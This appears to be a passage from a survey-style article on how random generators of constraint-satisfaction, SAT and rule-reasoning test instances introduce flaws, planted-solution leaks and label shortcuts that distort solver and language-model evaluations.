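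The exceptions were mainly experiments with three values and a hundred or more variables. Gent and colleagues repeated one that Frost and Dechter had published in 1994, which used Model B with 100 variables, three values, 92 constraints and a tightness of 4/9. Frost and Dechter had reported that half the instances were solvable, and Gent and colleagues got 49.8%. When they ran the same settings through a generator that cannot produce flawed values, 99.3% of the instances were solvable, so the apparent midpoint of the phase transition was largely a product of the original generator.

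They attribute much of this to flawed variables, but these can't explain the whole gap. In a sample of 100 Model B instances at this setting, only four contained a flawed variable. All 100 contained flawed values, however, with an average of 27 among the 300 values in an instance. Once a solver deletes those, values of neighbouring variables can lose their last remaining partner and be deleted too, and the deletions can spread through the instance. This probably accounts for most of the other unsolvable cases.

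Flaws also affect what an experiment shows about solvers. Many of the papers compared solving methods, and Gent and colleagues note that flawed instances favour methods that look for flaws. With the flawless generator, median search effort had a higher peak, and instances beyond the peak stayed much harder. But at 20 variables and ten values, the two generators gave almost the same curves, so the flaws would not have changed the conclusions of a typical small study.

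### The repairs and what they cost

Achlioptas and colleagues proposed a replacement, Model E, which draws forbidden value pairs at random from the whole instance instead of choosing constraints first, so the pairs rarely concentrate in one row. MacIntyre and colleagues found that its instances closely resembled those of Model B at 20 variables and ten values. However, the experimenter loses control over density. At that size, about 1,000 forbidden pairs are enough to link every variable to every other, although each constraint then forbids only about five of its 100 value pairs. Model E therefore can't readily produce instances with few but tight constraints, which real problems may well have.

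Gent and colleagues kept the original models but changed how they chose the forbidden pairs in each constraint. Their flawless generator first randomly matches each value of one variable with a different value of the other and keeps those pairs allowed. It then draws the forbidden pairs from the rest. Discarding constraints that forbid every pair containing some value would not be enough, because two values of *X* might both be allowed only with the same value of *Y*, and deleting that value would remove both. The team had overlooked this in an earlier report until Yeo Shao Hong sent a counterexample.

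They proved that almost all large flawless instances have a solution when the tightness is below 1/2 and there is fewer than one constraint for every two variables. This rules out the old failure, but Gao and Culberson found another at higher densities. A value of *X* can leave its neighbour only one choice, which leaves the next variable only one choice, and so on around a loop back to *X*. If the loop ends by requiring a different value of *X*, the original value is impossible. If this happens for every value of *X*, the instance is unsolvable, and Gao and Culberson call the structure centred on *X* a "flower". When each constraint forbids at least *d* − 1 value pairs, almost all large flawless instances contain a flower once the ratio of constraints to variables passes some fixed level. A program that checks three variables at a time can then prove them unsolvable in polynomial time.

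Gao and Culberson's own generator protects more pairs. It guarantees that proofs of unsolvability by resolution, the kind of reasoning behind most systematic solvers, are almost always exponentially long. The extra structure narrows the range of instances. For nine values, one version of their method allows at most 1,296 of the 362,880 ways of relabelling the values on each side of a constraint. Xu, Boussemart and colleagues (2007), in *Random constraint satisfaction*, object that generating random instances is no longer natural and easy with repairs of this type.

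Model RB changes how the settings grow with the number of variables, *n*. Xu and Li's *Exact Phase Transitions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* keeps the two steps of Model B almost unchanged, but sets the domain size to *n*ᵃ and the number of constraints to *rn* ln *n*, where *a* and *r* are constants. The example with 20 variables, ten values and 95 constraints corresponds to *a* = 0.77 and *r* = 1.59. With 80 variables, the same constants give 29 values and 556 constraints.

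The larger domain prevents the flaws. At a tightness of 0.38 and with ten values, the chance that a neighbour rules out a given value is at most 0.38¹⁰, or about 1 in 16,000. With 29 values, it is at most 0.38²⁹, or less than 1 in a trillion. This chance shrinks much faster than the number of constraints grows.

Model RB also has a threshold that Xu and Li could calculate exactly. The expected number of solutions is *d*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *p* is the tightness and *m* the number of constraints, and it equals 1 when

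*p* = 1 − *e*^(−*a*/*r*).

This calculation overestimates the threshold in random 3-SAT, but it gives the true threshold in Model RB because solutions are spread so evenly across instances. For the constants above, the threshold is 0.38, where earlier experiments with Model B at 20 variables had found very hard instances. Xu and Li later proved that almost all unsolvable instances of Model RB have no short proofs of unsolvability in a restricted form of resolution.

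The exact threshold holds only for some settings. For constraints between two variables, Xu and colleagues require a domain larger than the square root of *n* and a tightness of at most 1/2 at the threshold. *Exact Phase Transitions of Model RB with Slower-Growing Domains* (Liu, Xu and Zhou, 2020) relaxes these bounds to the cube root of *n* and about 0.80. Solver competitions have widely used Model RB, including instances built around a planted solution. But an experimenter who uses it cannot change the number of variables without also changing the domain size and the number of constraints, so these may be part of the reason a solver is slower at 80 variables than at 20.

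### Scaling up a generator that seems to work

The settings from the Frost and Dechter experiment also show how a generator can pass a test at one size and fail at another. Gent and colleagues varied the number of constraints. With only 20 constraints on 100 variables, one of 1,000 Model B instances was unsolvable, and it contained a flawed variable. Most experimenters would accept this 0.1% failure rate.

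Now suppose someone keeps one constraint for every five variables and raises the number of variables to 100,000. The chance that any one variable is flawed stays at about 7 in a million, but with a thousand times as many variables, about half the instances will contain a flawed one. With the flawless generator, almost all instances of this size would be solvable, because they have well under one constraint for every two variables. A solver's success rate on the Model B instances would therefore fall sharply even if the solver handled large problems perfectly.

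Scaling up also requires choosing what to hold constant. If the density stays fixed, each new variable adds neighbours to the existing ones, and the phase transition moves to a lower tightness. MacIntyre and colleagues calculate that with three values and full density, the transition falls below a tightness of 1/9 at about 20 variables. A constraint in Model B must forbid at least one pair in nine, so the model can't generate larger instances at the transition with these settings. They suggest fixing the average number of neighbours instead, which keeps the transition at roughly the same tightness.

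Evaluators of language models face the same risk when they make a test harder by raising a size setting, as happened with the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution at larger sizes. For random CSPs, at least, evaluators can check an instance for flawed variables in time proportional to its size. Gent and colleagues could do this for thousands of variables, well beyond what systematic solvers could usually handle. Evaluators have to run the check at the size the experiment will use, and it won't detect flowers.

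## Puzzles built around a known solution

A tester can ensure that every instance is solvable by choosing a solution first and building the instance around it. Researchers call this planting, hiding or forcing a solution. In random 3-SAT, the obvious way to do this makes the solution easier to find.

### Why testers want solvable instances

Local search cannot prove that an instance has no solution, so if a local search solver runs for a day and finds nothing, a tester can't tell whether the instance is unsolvable or the solver has failed. The standard remedy was to generate instances at random, run a systematic solver on each and discard those without a solution. In *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000) object that this restricts the test to instances a systematic solver can solve.

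The restriction matters because local search can handle much larger formulas near the threshold. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore ran the local search program WalkSAT on formulas with 10,000 variables there, while two leading systematic solvers could not practically solve formulas with about 1,000. Well above the threshold, filtering also leaves very few formulas. With 100 variables and six clauses per variable, at most one random formula in about 50,000 has a solution.

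### How a planted solution leaks

To plant a solution in 3-SAT, the generator picks a random assignment, then draws clauses as usual but rejects any that this assignment makes false. Any three variables can form eight clauses, and the planted assignment makes one of them false. Of the remaining seven, three have one true literal, three have two, and one has three. Under the planted assignment, that makes 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 12 true literals out of 21, or 4/7.

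An entry is true under the planted assignment when its sign matches the planted value. If the planted value of *x* is true, about 57% of the entries containing *x* appear without a "not". Anyone can therefore guess each variable's value by taking a majority vote over its signs.

The majority vote becomes more accurate as clause density rises. At a density of 4.27, a variable appears in about 13 clauses, with an average of 7.3 signs for the planted value and 5.5 against it, and the vote gets about 70% of the variables right. At a density of 20 it gets about 87% right, and at 100 over 99%. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) write in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that a majority vote solves naively planted formulas in linear time. Near the threshold, the vote can't solve them alone, but it gives a search a much better starting point than a random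 guess.

Planting also favours formulas with many solutions. A formula with 1,000 solutions can arise from any of 1,000 planted assignments, so the generator is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as a formula with only one solution. Xu, Boussemart and colleagues show that the average number of solutions in planted instances is E[*N*²]/E[*N*], where *N* is the number of solutions of an ordinary random instance and E denotes an average. For 100 variables and 427 clauses, this is about 300 million, compared with 219,000 for ordinary formulas. The extra solutions cluster around the planted one, and near the threshold most agree with it on about three-quarters of the variables.

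### Two repairs

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore plant an assignment together with its opposite, which flips every value. The generator also rejects clauses whose entries are all true under the first assignment, since the opposite assignment violates them. For any three variables, six possible clauses remain, and nine of their 18 entries are true, so the signs no longer favour either assignment.

Jia, Moore and Strain (2007), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, plant a single assignment but draw each clause with a probability proportional to *q*ᵗ, where *t* is the number of entries the assignment makes true. With *q* below 1, clauses with several true entries become rarer. To find the balance point, subtract the false entries from the true ones in each type of clause. The difference is −1 for the three clauses with one true entry, +1 for the three with two,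 and +3 for the one with three. The weighted total is zero when

−3*q* + 3*q*² + 3*q*³ = 0, or *q*² + *q* = 1,

which gives *q* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

| True entries in the clause | Ordinary random | One planted | Opposite pair | Weighted, *q* = 0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 42.9% | 50% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 42.9% | 50% | 35.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
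| **Entries that agree with the assignment** | **50%** | **57.1%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Pairs of entries both true or both false** | **50%** | **42.9%** | **33.3%** | **38.2%** |

(For ordinary formulas, the comparison is with an arbitrary assignment.)

The leak's effect depends on the solver. zChaff, a systematic solver, takes the majority of signs into account when it guesses. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore tested it on formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and at least 20 clauses per variable. It needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer guesses on formulas with one planted assignment than on ordinary formulas, which have no solution at these densities. With an opposite pair planted, it needed almost as many guesses as on ordinary formulas. Satz, another systematic solver, always tries "false" first regardless of the signs, and all three types were about equally hard for it.

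Local search can still exploit the opposite pair. Once a few variables agree with one of the two assignments, the search tends to set their neighbours to agree with it too. Jia and colleagues report that, at a density of 5.5, WalkSAT's running time grows only polynomially on formulas with an opposite pair but exponentially on the weighted ones. Survey propagation, a third kind of solver, passes messages between clauses and variables. With 10,000 variables, it solved formulas with one planted assignment up to a density of about 5.6 and those with an opposite pair up to about 4.8. On the balanced weighted formulas it failed at 4.25, as it did on ordinary ones.

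Lowering *q* further makes most entries disagree with the planted assignment. At *q* = 0.3, only 42% agree. Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive, and at high enough densities WalkSAT failed on them with only 200 variables. But the signs still reveal information about the solution, and a solver written for this generator could set each variable to match the minority of its entries.

The last row of the table shows that, under both repairs, two entries in the same clause have opposite truth values 62% to 67% of the time instead of 50%, so the signs still carry information about how the variables relate. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) ranks planting methods by how many entries one must consider together to detect the planted assignment. Keeping only clauses with an odd number of true entries balances both single entries and pairs,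 but each clause then amounts to a linear equation, and anyone who knows the rule can solve the whole set by Gaussian elimination. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, which can plant several solutions at chosen distances from one another, and suggest adding a little noise.

### Latin squares and the placing of holes

Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues looked for a problem in which planting a solution is more natural. A Latin square of order *n* is an *n* × *n* grid filled with *n* colours so that no colour repeats in any row or column, like a sudoku without the boxes. Their generator produces a full square through a long series of random changes, then erases some cells. The solver must fill the erased cells, and at least one solution always exists.

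As the number of holes increased, difficulty followed an easy-hard-easy pattern for squares of order 30, 33 and 36, with both local and systematic search. The peak coincided with a sharp drop in the share of frozen variables, from nearly 100% to nearly zero. A frozen variable has the same value in every solution. A transition from solvable to unsolvable instances can't explain the peak, because every instance is solvable.

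The 2000 paper describes the generator as sampling uniformly from solvable puzzles. *Balance and Filtering in Structured Satisfiable Problems* (Kautz, Ruan and colleagues), whose authors include all four from the 2000 paper, corrected this a year later. It gives two puzzles with the same pattern of holes. The first has two solutions and the second has one, so the generator is twice as likely to produce the first. The generator therefore favors puzzles with many solutions, as planted 3-SAT does.

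They also found that the position of the holes greatly affects difficulty. A row with one hole is trivial to complete, and random erasing often leaves rows or columns with only a few holes. The balanced generator puts the same or nearly the same number of holes in every row and column. The variance in the number of holes per row or column was between 5.4 and 8.2 for random holes and at most 0.2 for balanced holes. The table gives the median effort at each generator's difficulty peak for squares of order 33. Sato is a third systematic solver, and the filtered generator colours cells one by one and discards unsolvable results.

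| Generator | WalkSAT, changes of value | Satz, backtracks | Sato, branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square, random holes | 4 million | 41 | 300,000 |
| Partial colouring, filtered | 100 million | 394 | 1.5 million |
| Full square, balanced holes | 600 million | 4,984 | 8 million |

Balancing made the hardest puzzles about 120 times harder for Satz and 150 times harder for WalkSAT. At the other extreme, if the holes take up whole columns, a program can fill the square column by column in polynomial time. The number of holes is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows their pattern.

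Difficulty also depended heavily on how the puzzles were translated into SAT. Kautz and colleagues tried two versions. The shorter one requires that every cell has a colour and that no colour repeats in a row or column. The longer one adds rules that these imply, for example that every colour appears in every row. On squares of order 28, Satz needed at most one backtrack with the longer version, but over 100,000 with the shorter one when there were many holes. For WalkSAT, the shorter version was somewhat easier at the peak. Because balance slowed several different solvers, Kautz and colleagues conjecture that it makes a puzzle inherently harder, whereas the effect of the encoding depends on the solver.

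### Forcing a solution in Model RB

Simple planting works much better in Model RB, whose domains grow with the number of variables. The generator picks a solution, then builds each constraint by allowing the value pair that the solution uses and drawing the other allowed pairs at random.

In the earlier example, 20 variables have ten values each and every constraint allows 62 of 100 pairs. To plant a solution, the generator fixes one allowed pair in each constraint and draws the other 61 from the remaining 99. Within a constraint, the planted value of a variable then has 6.5 allowed partners on average, and each other value has 6.2. With 80 variables and 29 values each, the averages are 18.3 and 18.0. The gap stays at about 0.4 partners, but larger domains bring more chance variation and more values that could be mistaken for the planted one. In planted 3-SAT at a fixed density, by contrast,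 the majority vote is as informative for large formulas as for small ones.

The second bias also fades. Below the threshold, solutions in Model RB are spread so evenly across instances that E[*N*²]/E[*N*] approaches E[*N*], which means forcing a solution hardly changes the expected number of solutions. Xu and colleagues also show that most solutions lie far from the forced one, as they would in an unforced instance. In *Hiding solutions in model RB*, Zhou (2021) proves that the forced and unforced distributions become alike as instances grow, whether one or two solutions are planted.

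These results describe the limit, so experiments are needed to check whether they hold at practical sizes. Xu and colleagues compared forced instances with solvable unforced ones at sizes from 20 to 40 variables, using both systematic and local search, and found them almost equally hard. They also started a local search with some variables already set to their values in the forced solution. Setting 10% or 30% of the variables this way made little difference, but setting 50% made a larger one.

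One forced instance with 100 variables and 40 values, frb100-40, remained unsolved for more than 20 years, although it was known to have a solution. Uğurlu (2026), in *frb100-40 After Two Decades*, reports that one of 56 runs finally found a solution in July 2026, after about 696 billion steps. Another 168 runs, using three programs, found no solution. Of these, 112 ended with only two constraints broken, yet their final assignments differed from the known solution on an average of 96 of the 100 variables, compared with 97.5 for random assignments. An assignment that broke so few constraints thus gave hardly any hint of the known solution, though other solutions may exist.

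The smaller instances in this family have become much easier to solve. No solver in a 2005 competition solved a 53-variable instance within ten minutes, but Uğurlu's program solved 59-variable instances in all 125 runs, with a median time of 11 seconds.

### AI tests that start from the answer

Writing the answer first is attractive for AI tests because the evaluator knows a correct answer without having to solve the puzzle. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), for example, a language model reads fragments of a fictional record and has to work out both the question and the answer. A solver confirms that each generated puzzle has only the intended solution, and a further check confirms that removing any single clue would allow a second solution.

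These checks are useful, but uniqueness doesn't rule out a leak. A naively planted 3-SAT formula with enough clauses has only one solution, and the majority vote works best on such formulas. If a puzzle can have several solutions, the evaluator has to accept any of them. The 100-variable formulas above have 300 million solutions on average, so checking a model's answer only against the planted assignment would reject many correct answers.

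The choice of which solution to count as correct can make the answer predictable. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026), a study of language models that must satisfy fixed constraints, tested five standard benchmarks and found that rules using no model solve three of them. The expected answers for graph colouring and for placing queens on a chessboard followed a standard construction that a two-line routine could reproduce.

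Evaluators can look for such leaks by running simple rules, such as a sign count, on their own tests. At small sizes they can also compare planted puzzles with randomly generated ones that a solver has filtered, as Xu and colleagues did. A model that does much better on the planted ones is probably benefiting from the way the generator built them. Even if a sign count would solve a puzzle, a language model may not be using it, just as Satz gained little from signs that helped zChaff enormously. The risk is greater for a model trained on the same generator's output, because it has many examples to learn the pattern from. The risk also arises when a generator picks a true-or-false label first and then looks for rules to fit it, as in some rule-reasoning data sets.

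## Rule-reasoning data sets: one task, different sampling methods

In a rule-reasoning test, a model reads facts and if-then rules in English and decides whether another statement follows from them. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced RuleTaker, a widely used generated data set of this kind, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on generated examples and tested them on new ones. The models reached 99% accuracy, and at least 95% on problems that required much longer chains of inference than those in training. Clark and colleagues proposed that transformers could serve as limited "soft theorem provers".

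Two later teams kept the task but sampled the problems differently, and models that had scored almost perfectly did far worse. Both teams used early transformers with fewer than a billion parameters, trained on labelled examples to answer without writing out any steps. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but the problem they found can affect any test whose generator also supplied the training data.

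### What RuleTaker's language allows and what its generator produces

*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2022) gives a small example that asks whether Bob is green, given that Bob is round, anyone round is big, and big people are not green. Bob is round, so he is big and therefore not green. A solver reaches this answer by propagation alone, without guessing.

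The same language can express much harder problems. One rule in the original data is "if the tiger is not big and not blue, then it is cold", which is equivalent to the clause "big, or blue, or cold". With "not" in the right places, such rules can express every 3-SAT clause, so deciding whether a set of them is consistent is NP-complete.

That result is about the language, so the generator might still produce only easy instances. To find out, Richardson and Sabharwal translated RuleTaker into SAT and ran Z3, a conventional solver, on it. The table compares Z3's effort on RuleTaker with its effort on three data sets they generated themselves.

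| Data set | Variables | Dead ends, mean | Dead ends, median | Guesses, mean | Guesses, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | – | 0.0 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Food rules | 5–12 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Occupation rules | 16–70 | 7.6 | 6 | 29.7 | 6 |
| Larger food rules | 20–50 | 22.0 | 13 | 29.3 | 13 |

At least half the RuleTaker instances needed no guesses, but the mean was 6.6, higher than for the small food rules, so some instances needed many. These guesses almost never led to a dead end. Richardson and Sabharwal warn that the number of guesses depends heavily on the solver's internals, so the number of dead ends is probably the better guide to difficulty here.

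### Putting hard formulas into English

Richardson and Sabharwal's generator first builds a random formula. It picks a number of clauses that keeps the clause density within a chosen range, then draws the clauses much as the standard 3-SAT generator does. It then fills in an English template for each clause, and the model has to determine whether all the resulting sentences can be true together. For most instances, Richardson and Sabharwal chose densities at which 40% to 60% of formulas are satisfiable, since formulas near the satisfiability threshold are hardest for solvers.

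One set of templates produces food rules that can be read as conditions on a recipe, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". The other produces sentences about occupations, such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker". A rule about everyone applies separately to each named person, so a formula with five to eight variables can expand to one with as many as 70. The variable counts of the two sets are therefore hard to compare. T5, one of the two main models in the study, solved 92.9% of the occupation problems with 60 or 70 variables, but only 88.3% of the food problems with 12. Richardson and Sabharwal suggest that it had learned to exploit the repetition across people.

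The researchers acknowledge that all these formulas are tiny by the standards of SAT research. They kept the formulas small partly because the models could read only short texts.

For a direct comparison, they also built a hard test in RuleTaker's own language. RuleTaker contains plain facts and rules with one condition, whereas a 3-SAT clause always has three different variables. They therefore let the generator draw the same variable more than once. The clause "red, or red, or red" is equivalent to the fact that the lion is red, and a clause with two different variables becomes a rule with one condition. The hard test used five to seven variables. With six, about 3% of draws use one variable three times and 42% use one exactly twice.

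| Model trained on RuleTaker | Ordinary RuleTaker test | Hard RuleTaker test |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 97.5% | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 59.6% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 43.0% | 50.0% |

The near-perfect scores clearly did not extend to the rest of the language, but it is less clear that harder search caused the drop. The new generator also combined facts and rules in proportions the models had not seen in training, which could have hurt them even on easy problems. Richardson and Sabharwal attribute the drop to a modest increase in difficulty, though they say the exact distribution of problems in the RuleTaker domain is unclear. Testing the same models on easy instances from the new generator would help separate the two causes.

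The drop doesn't reflect a fixed limit of these models either. When Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on about 150,000 food problems, most of them from near the threshold, it got 93.4% of new ones right. But its accuracy was only 51.8%, barely better than a coin toss, on formulas with 50 variables near the threshold, so it had not learned a method that works at every size.

### Hard, naive and biased training samples

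Richardson and Sabharwal also tested how the choice of training problems affects what a model learns. They trained three copies of T5, each on a different sample of food problems with ten variables. The "hard" sample came from near the threshold, the "naive" sample from a wide range of densities, and the "biased" sample from the two extremes, where almost all formulas are satisfiable or almost none are. They then tested each copy on problems with five to ten variables.

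| Training sample | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| Naive | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 92.4% | 86.4% |

The hard sample gave the best results on both kinds of problem, and the naive sample was only marginally better than the deliberately biased one. A likely reason is that most formulas in a wide range of densities are far from the threshold, where a model can do well just by counting sentences. Near the threshold, the count barely predicts the answer.

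"Easy" and "hard" describe the formulas' distance from the threshold, which did not always match how accurately the models solved them. At 12 variables, the T5 trained on all sizes from 5 to 12 got 88.5% of the hard problems right and 85.0% of the easy ones.

Sampling near the threshold doesn't guarantee difficult instances. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, generated sets of sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", with settings that made about half the sets satisfiable. They used a theorem prover to find a contradiction in each of the others. Depending on the types of sentence allowed, between 29% and 86% of these contradictions had proofs of 12 lines or fewer. Proofs used about as many sentences in larger sets as in smaller ones, with an average of 3.50 in sets of 15 to 30 and 3.58 in sets of 30 to 45. A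 few sentences were enough to make the whole set unsatisfiable, as flawed variables are in a large CSP.

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) give a similar warning about their own data in *Natural Language Satisfiability*. Their theorem prover took much longer on instances from the region around 50%, but they think some of these are probably still trivial.

Training only on hard problems can also leave a model weaker on easy ones. Schlegel and colleagues trained one group of models on ordinary random problems and another on problems whose contradictions had long proofs. Averaged over five types of language, the first group recognised 93% of contradictions with short proofs and 68% of those with very long proofs. The second group recognised 92% of those with very long proofs but only 59% of those with short ones. Both groups were weaker on satisfiable sets, averaging 70% and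 67%, so part of their success may reflect a tendency to answer "unsatisfiable". Even so, each group did best on proofs like those it had trained on.

### SimpleLogic and the trouble with uniform sampling

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler language, SimpleLogic, in which no instance requires guessing. Each instance describes one person, Alice, using between 5 and 30 adjectives, called predicates. It lists some predicates as facts and gives rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". Each rule has one to three conditions and no "not". The query is a single predicate, and the correct answer is "true" if that predicate follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise.

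A short procedure called forward chaining solves every instance. It applies each rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The *reasoning depth* is roughly the number of rounds needed to answer the query, and in SimpleLogic it goes up to 6. Zhang and colleagues set the parameters of BERT, an early transformer, by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one round. With these settings, BERT solved every problem up to depth 10. BERT can therefore represent the correct procedure, but it remains to be shown whether training on examples will find it.

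The obvious way to draw training examples is to make every possible instance equally likely. But over 99.99% of the examples would then have 30 predicates and 120 rules, the maximum of both. The reason is the same as for drawing numbers from 1 to 999, most of which have three digits. With 30 predicates, one can write

30 × 29 + 435 × 28 + 4,060 × 27 = 122,670

different rules, where the three terms count rules with one, two and three conditions. Each extra rule multiplies the number of possible lists by 122,670, so lists with 120 rules outnumber all shorter lists combined by more than 100,000 to one. Fewer predicates allow fewer different rules and shorter lists, so those instances are rarer still. A model trained on such a sample would practically never see a problem with 10 rules.

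### Rule-Priority and Label-Priority on one example

Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods, both of which can produce every instance in SimpleLogic. A small example with six predicates, A to F, shows how they differ.

*Rule-Priority* draws the rules first and then works out the answers. It picks the numbers of predicates, facts and rules from wide ranges, so that small and large instances both appear. Suppose it draws the facts B and C and these three rules:

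- if A and B, then D
- if B, then E
- if B and C, then F

Forward chaining proves E and F in the first round. Nothing proves A, so the first rule never applies, and A and D are false. The generator then picks one of the six predicates as the query.

*Label-Priority* starts from the answers. For example, it might label B, C, E and F true and A and D false. It then makes B and C facts and looks for rules that fit the labels. The three rules above all fit, so it can produce the same instance. However, it would reject the rule "if B, then D", because B is true and D is labeled false. Rule-Priority could draw that rule and would then mark D as true. The full version of Label-Priority also arranges the predicates in layers and gives each predicate above the bottom layer a rule from the layer below, which creates longer chains.

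Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 instances with each method, 80,000 for each reasoning depth from 0 to 6, and set some aside for testing. They trained one BERT model on each method's data and tested both models on both test sets.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
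| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

The two failures look quite different. The model trained on Rule-Priority did almost perfectly on Label-Priority problems up to depth 2, then did steadily worse at greater depths. The model trained on Label-Priority got a third of Rule-Priority problems wrong at depth 1 and nearly half wrong at depth 2.

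A model trained on a mixture of data from both methods did well on both. But when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly, so that predicates tended to have more alternative proofs, this model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.6% to 55.2%.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

In the Rule-Priority data, a model can often guess the answer by counting rules. The answer was "true" for 49.9% of the instances with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

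Adding a rule can make more predicates provable, but never fewer. In the example above, four of the six predicates are true. Adding "if B, then A" makes A true, and the first rule then proves D, so all six are true. Any generator that chooses rules without regard to the answer will therefore tend to produce more "true" answers as the number of rules grows.

Zhang and colleagues expect this pattern in any data set not deliberately built to avoid it. They also found it under uniform sampling and Label-Priority, though with a somewhat different shape each time. Their argument doesn't fully explain the Label-Priority result, because that method assigns the answers before it draws rules. Selecting equal numbers of instances at each depth may have contributed.

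Other counts help predict the answer for similar reasons. More facts make a "true" answer more likely. Longer rules make it less likely, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold.

One can remove such a shortcut by discarding instances until half of those with each rule count are "true". If a share *p* is "true" and *p* is above one half, only a share 2(1 − *p*) survives. To end up with as many instances as before, one has to generate

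1 / [2(1 − *p*)]

times as many. At 80 rules, that is nearly seven times as many. The cost rises quickly when several features have to be balanced together, as these cases from Zhang and colleagues show. Rule length here includes the conclusion, and a fact counts as a rule of length one.

| Instances with | Share "true" | Instances to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
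| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

Zhang and colleagues balanced only the rule count, and only up to 80 rules, which covers about 90% of the instances. This took 5.6 million instances and 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They then trained a new model on the balanced data. The table compares it with the original model at depth 6.

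| Trained on | Rule-Priority test | Balanced test | Label-Priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The original model lost about seven points when the rule count stopped being informative, so it had been using that shortcut. Removing the shortcut from the training data raised the score on Label-Priority by 11 points, but the new model still scored far lower there than on its own data. It may have been using other shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are too many possible shortcuts, alone and in combination, for anyone to find and remove them all.

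### Does failure under a second method mean the model cannot reason?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models have "not learned to reason". They point out that the correct procedure doesn't depend on how the instances are sampled. A model that had learned forward chaining exactly would score 100% on both data sets, so a model that scores 57% on either one has not learned it exactly.

The model may have learned more than shortcuts. After training on Rule-Priority, it got 99.3% of the Label-Priority problems right at depth 2 and 88.3% of the balanced problems at depth 6. Counting rules cannot explain these results. The model could have learned a procedure that works for short chains but fails on longer or more complex ones, and used shortcuts in some of the cases where the procedure fails. Comparing problems at equal depth also doesn't fully equalise their difficulty, because two problems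 of depth 6 can differ in how many rules and alternative proofs a model has to keep track of.

Another experiment supports a mixed explanation. Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, trained models on rule problems that did contain "not" and then made small logical changes to the test problems, such as adding a condition to a rule. RoBERTa's score fell from 1.00 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (Three computer science graduate students scored 0.88 on a sample of the changed problems, so even people who can reason make mistakes on them.)

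In a control experiment, Sanyal and colleagues dropped the answer "unknown" and gave every set of facts and rules equally many true and false statements, so that no count of facts or rules could predict the answer. RoBERTa improved to 0.83, still well below its near-perfect score on problems like those in training. They conclude that shortcuts are only part of the explanation. However, a model could still take shortcuts using features that connect a statement to the rules, such as how many rules have that statement as their conclusion.

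The training method also matters. BERT was trained only on problems and their answers, whereas Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, trained transformers on written-out solutions to 3-SAT formulas, including the guesses and backtracking. These models performed well on formulas from a different distribution with the same number of variables, but not on formulas with more variables than in training.

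*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn a general procedure even from rewards for correct final answers, if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps. In the paper's task, a model reads a jumbled list of links that form two chains and must find the end of the chain that contains a given point. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain link by link, and that this procedure carries over to longer chains. But the training data must include enough easy instances that start near the end of a chain. If these are too rare, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer. This agrees with Schlegel and colleagues' finding that hard problems alone make a poor training set.

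A high score on problems from the training generator is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general method, but researchers still infer this from such scores. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) presents a new type of model that was trained on 5,000 RuleTaker examples and scored 97.6% on 3,000 others, and treats the score as proof that the model can reason. RoBERTa had already scored 98.7% on RuleTaker but only 59.6% on the hard version.

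### Models that did not train on the generator

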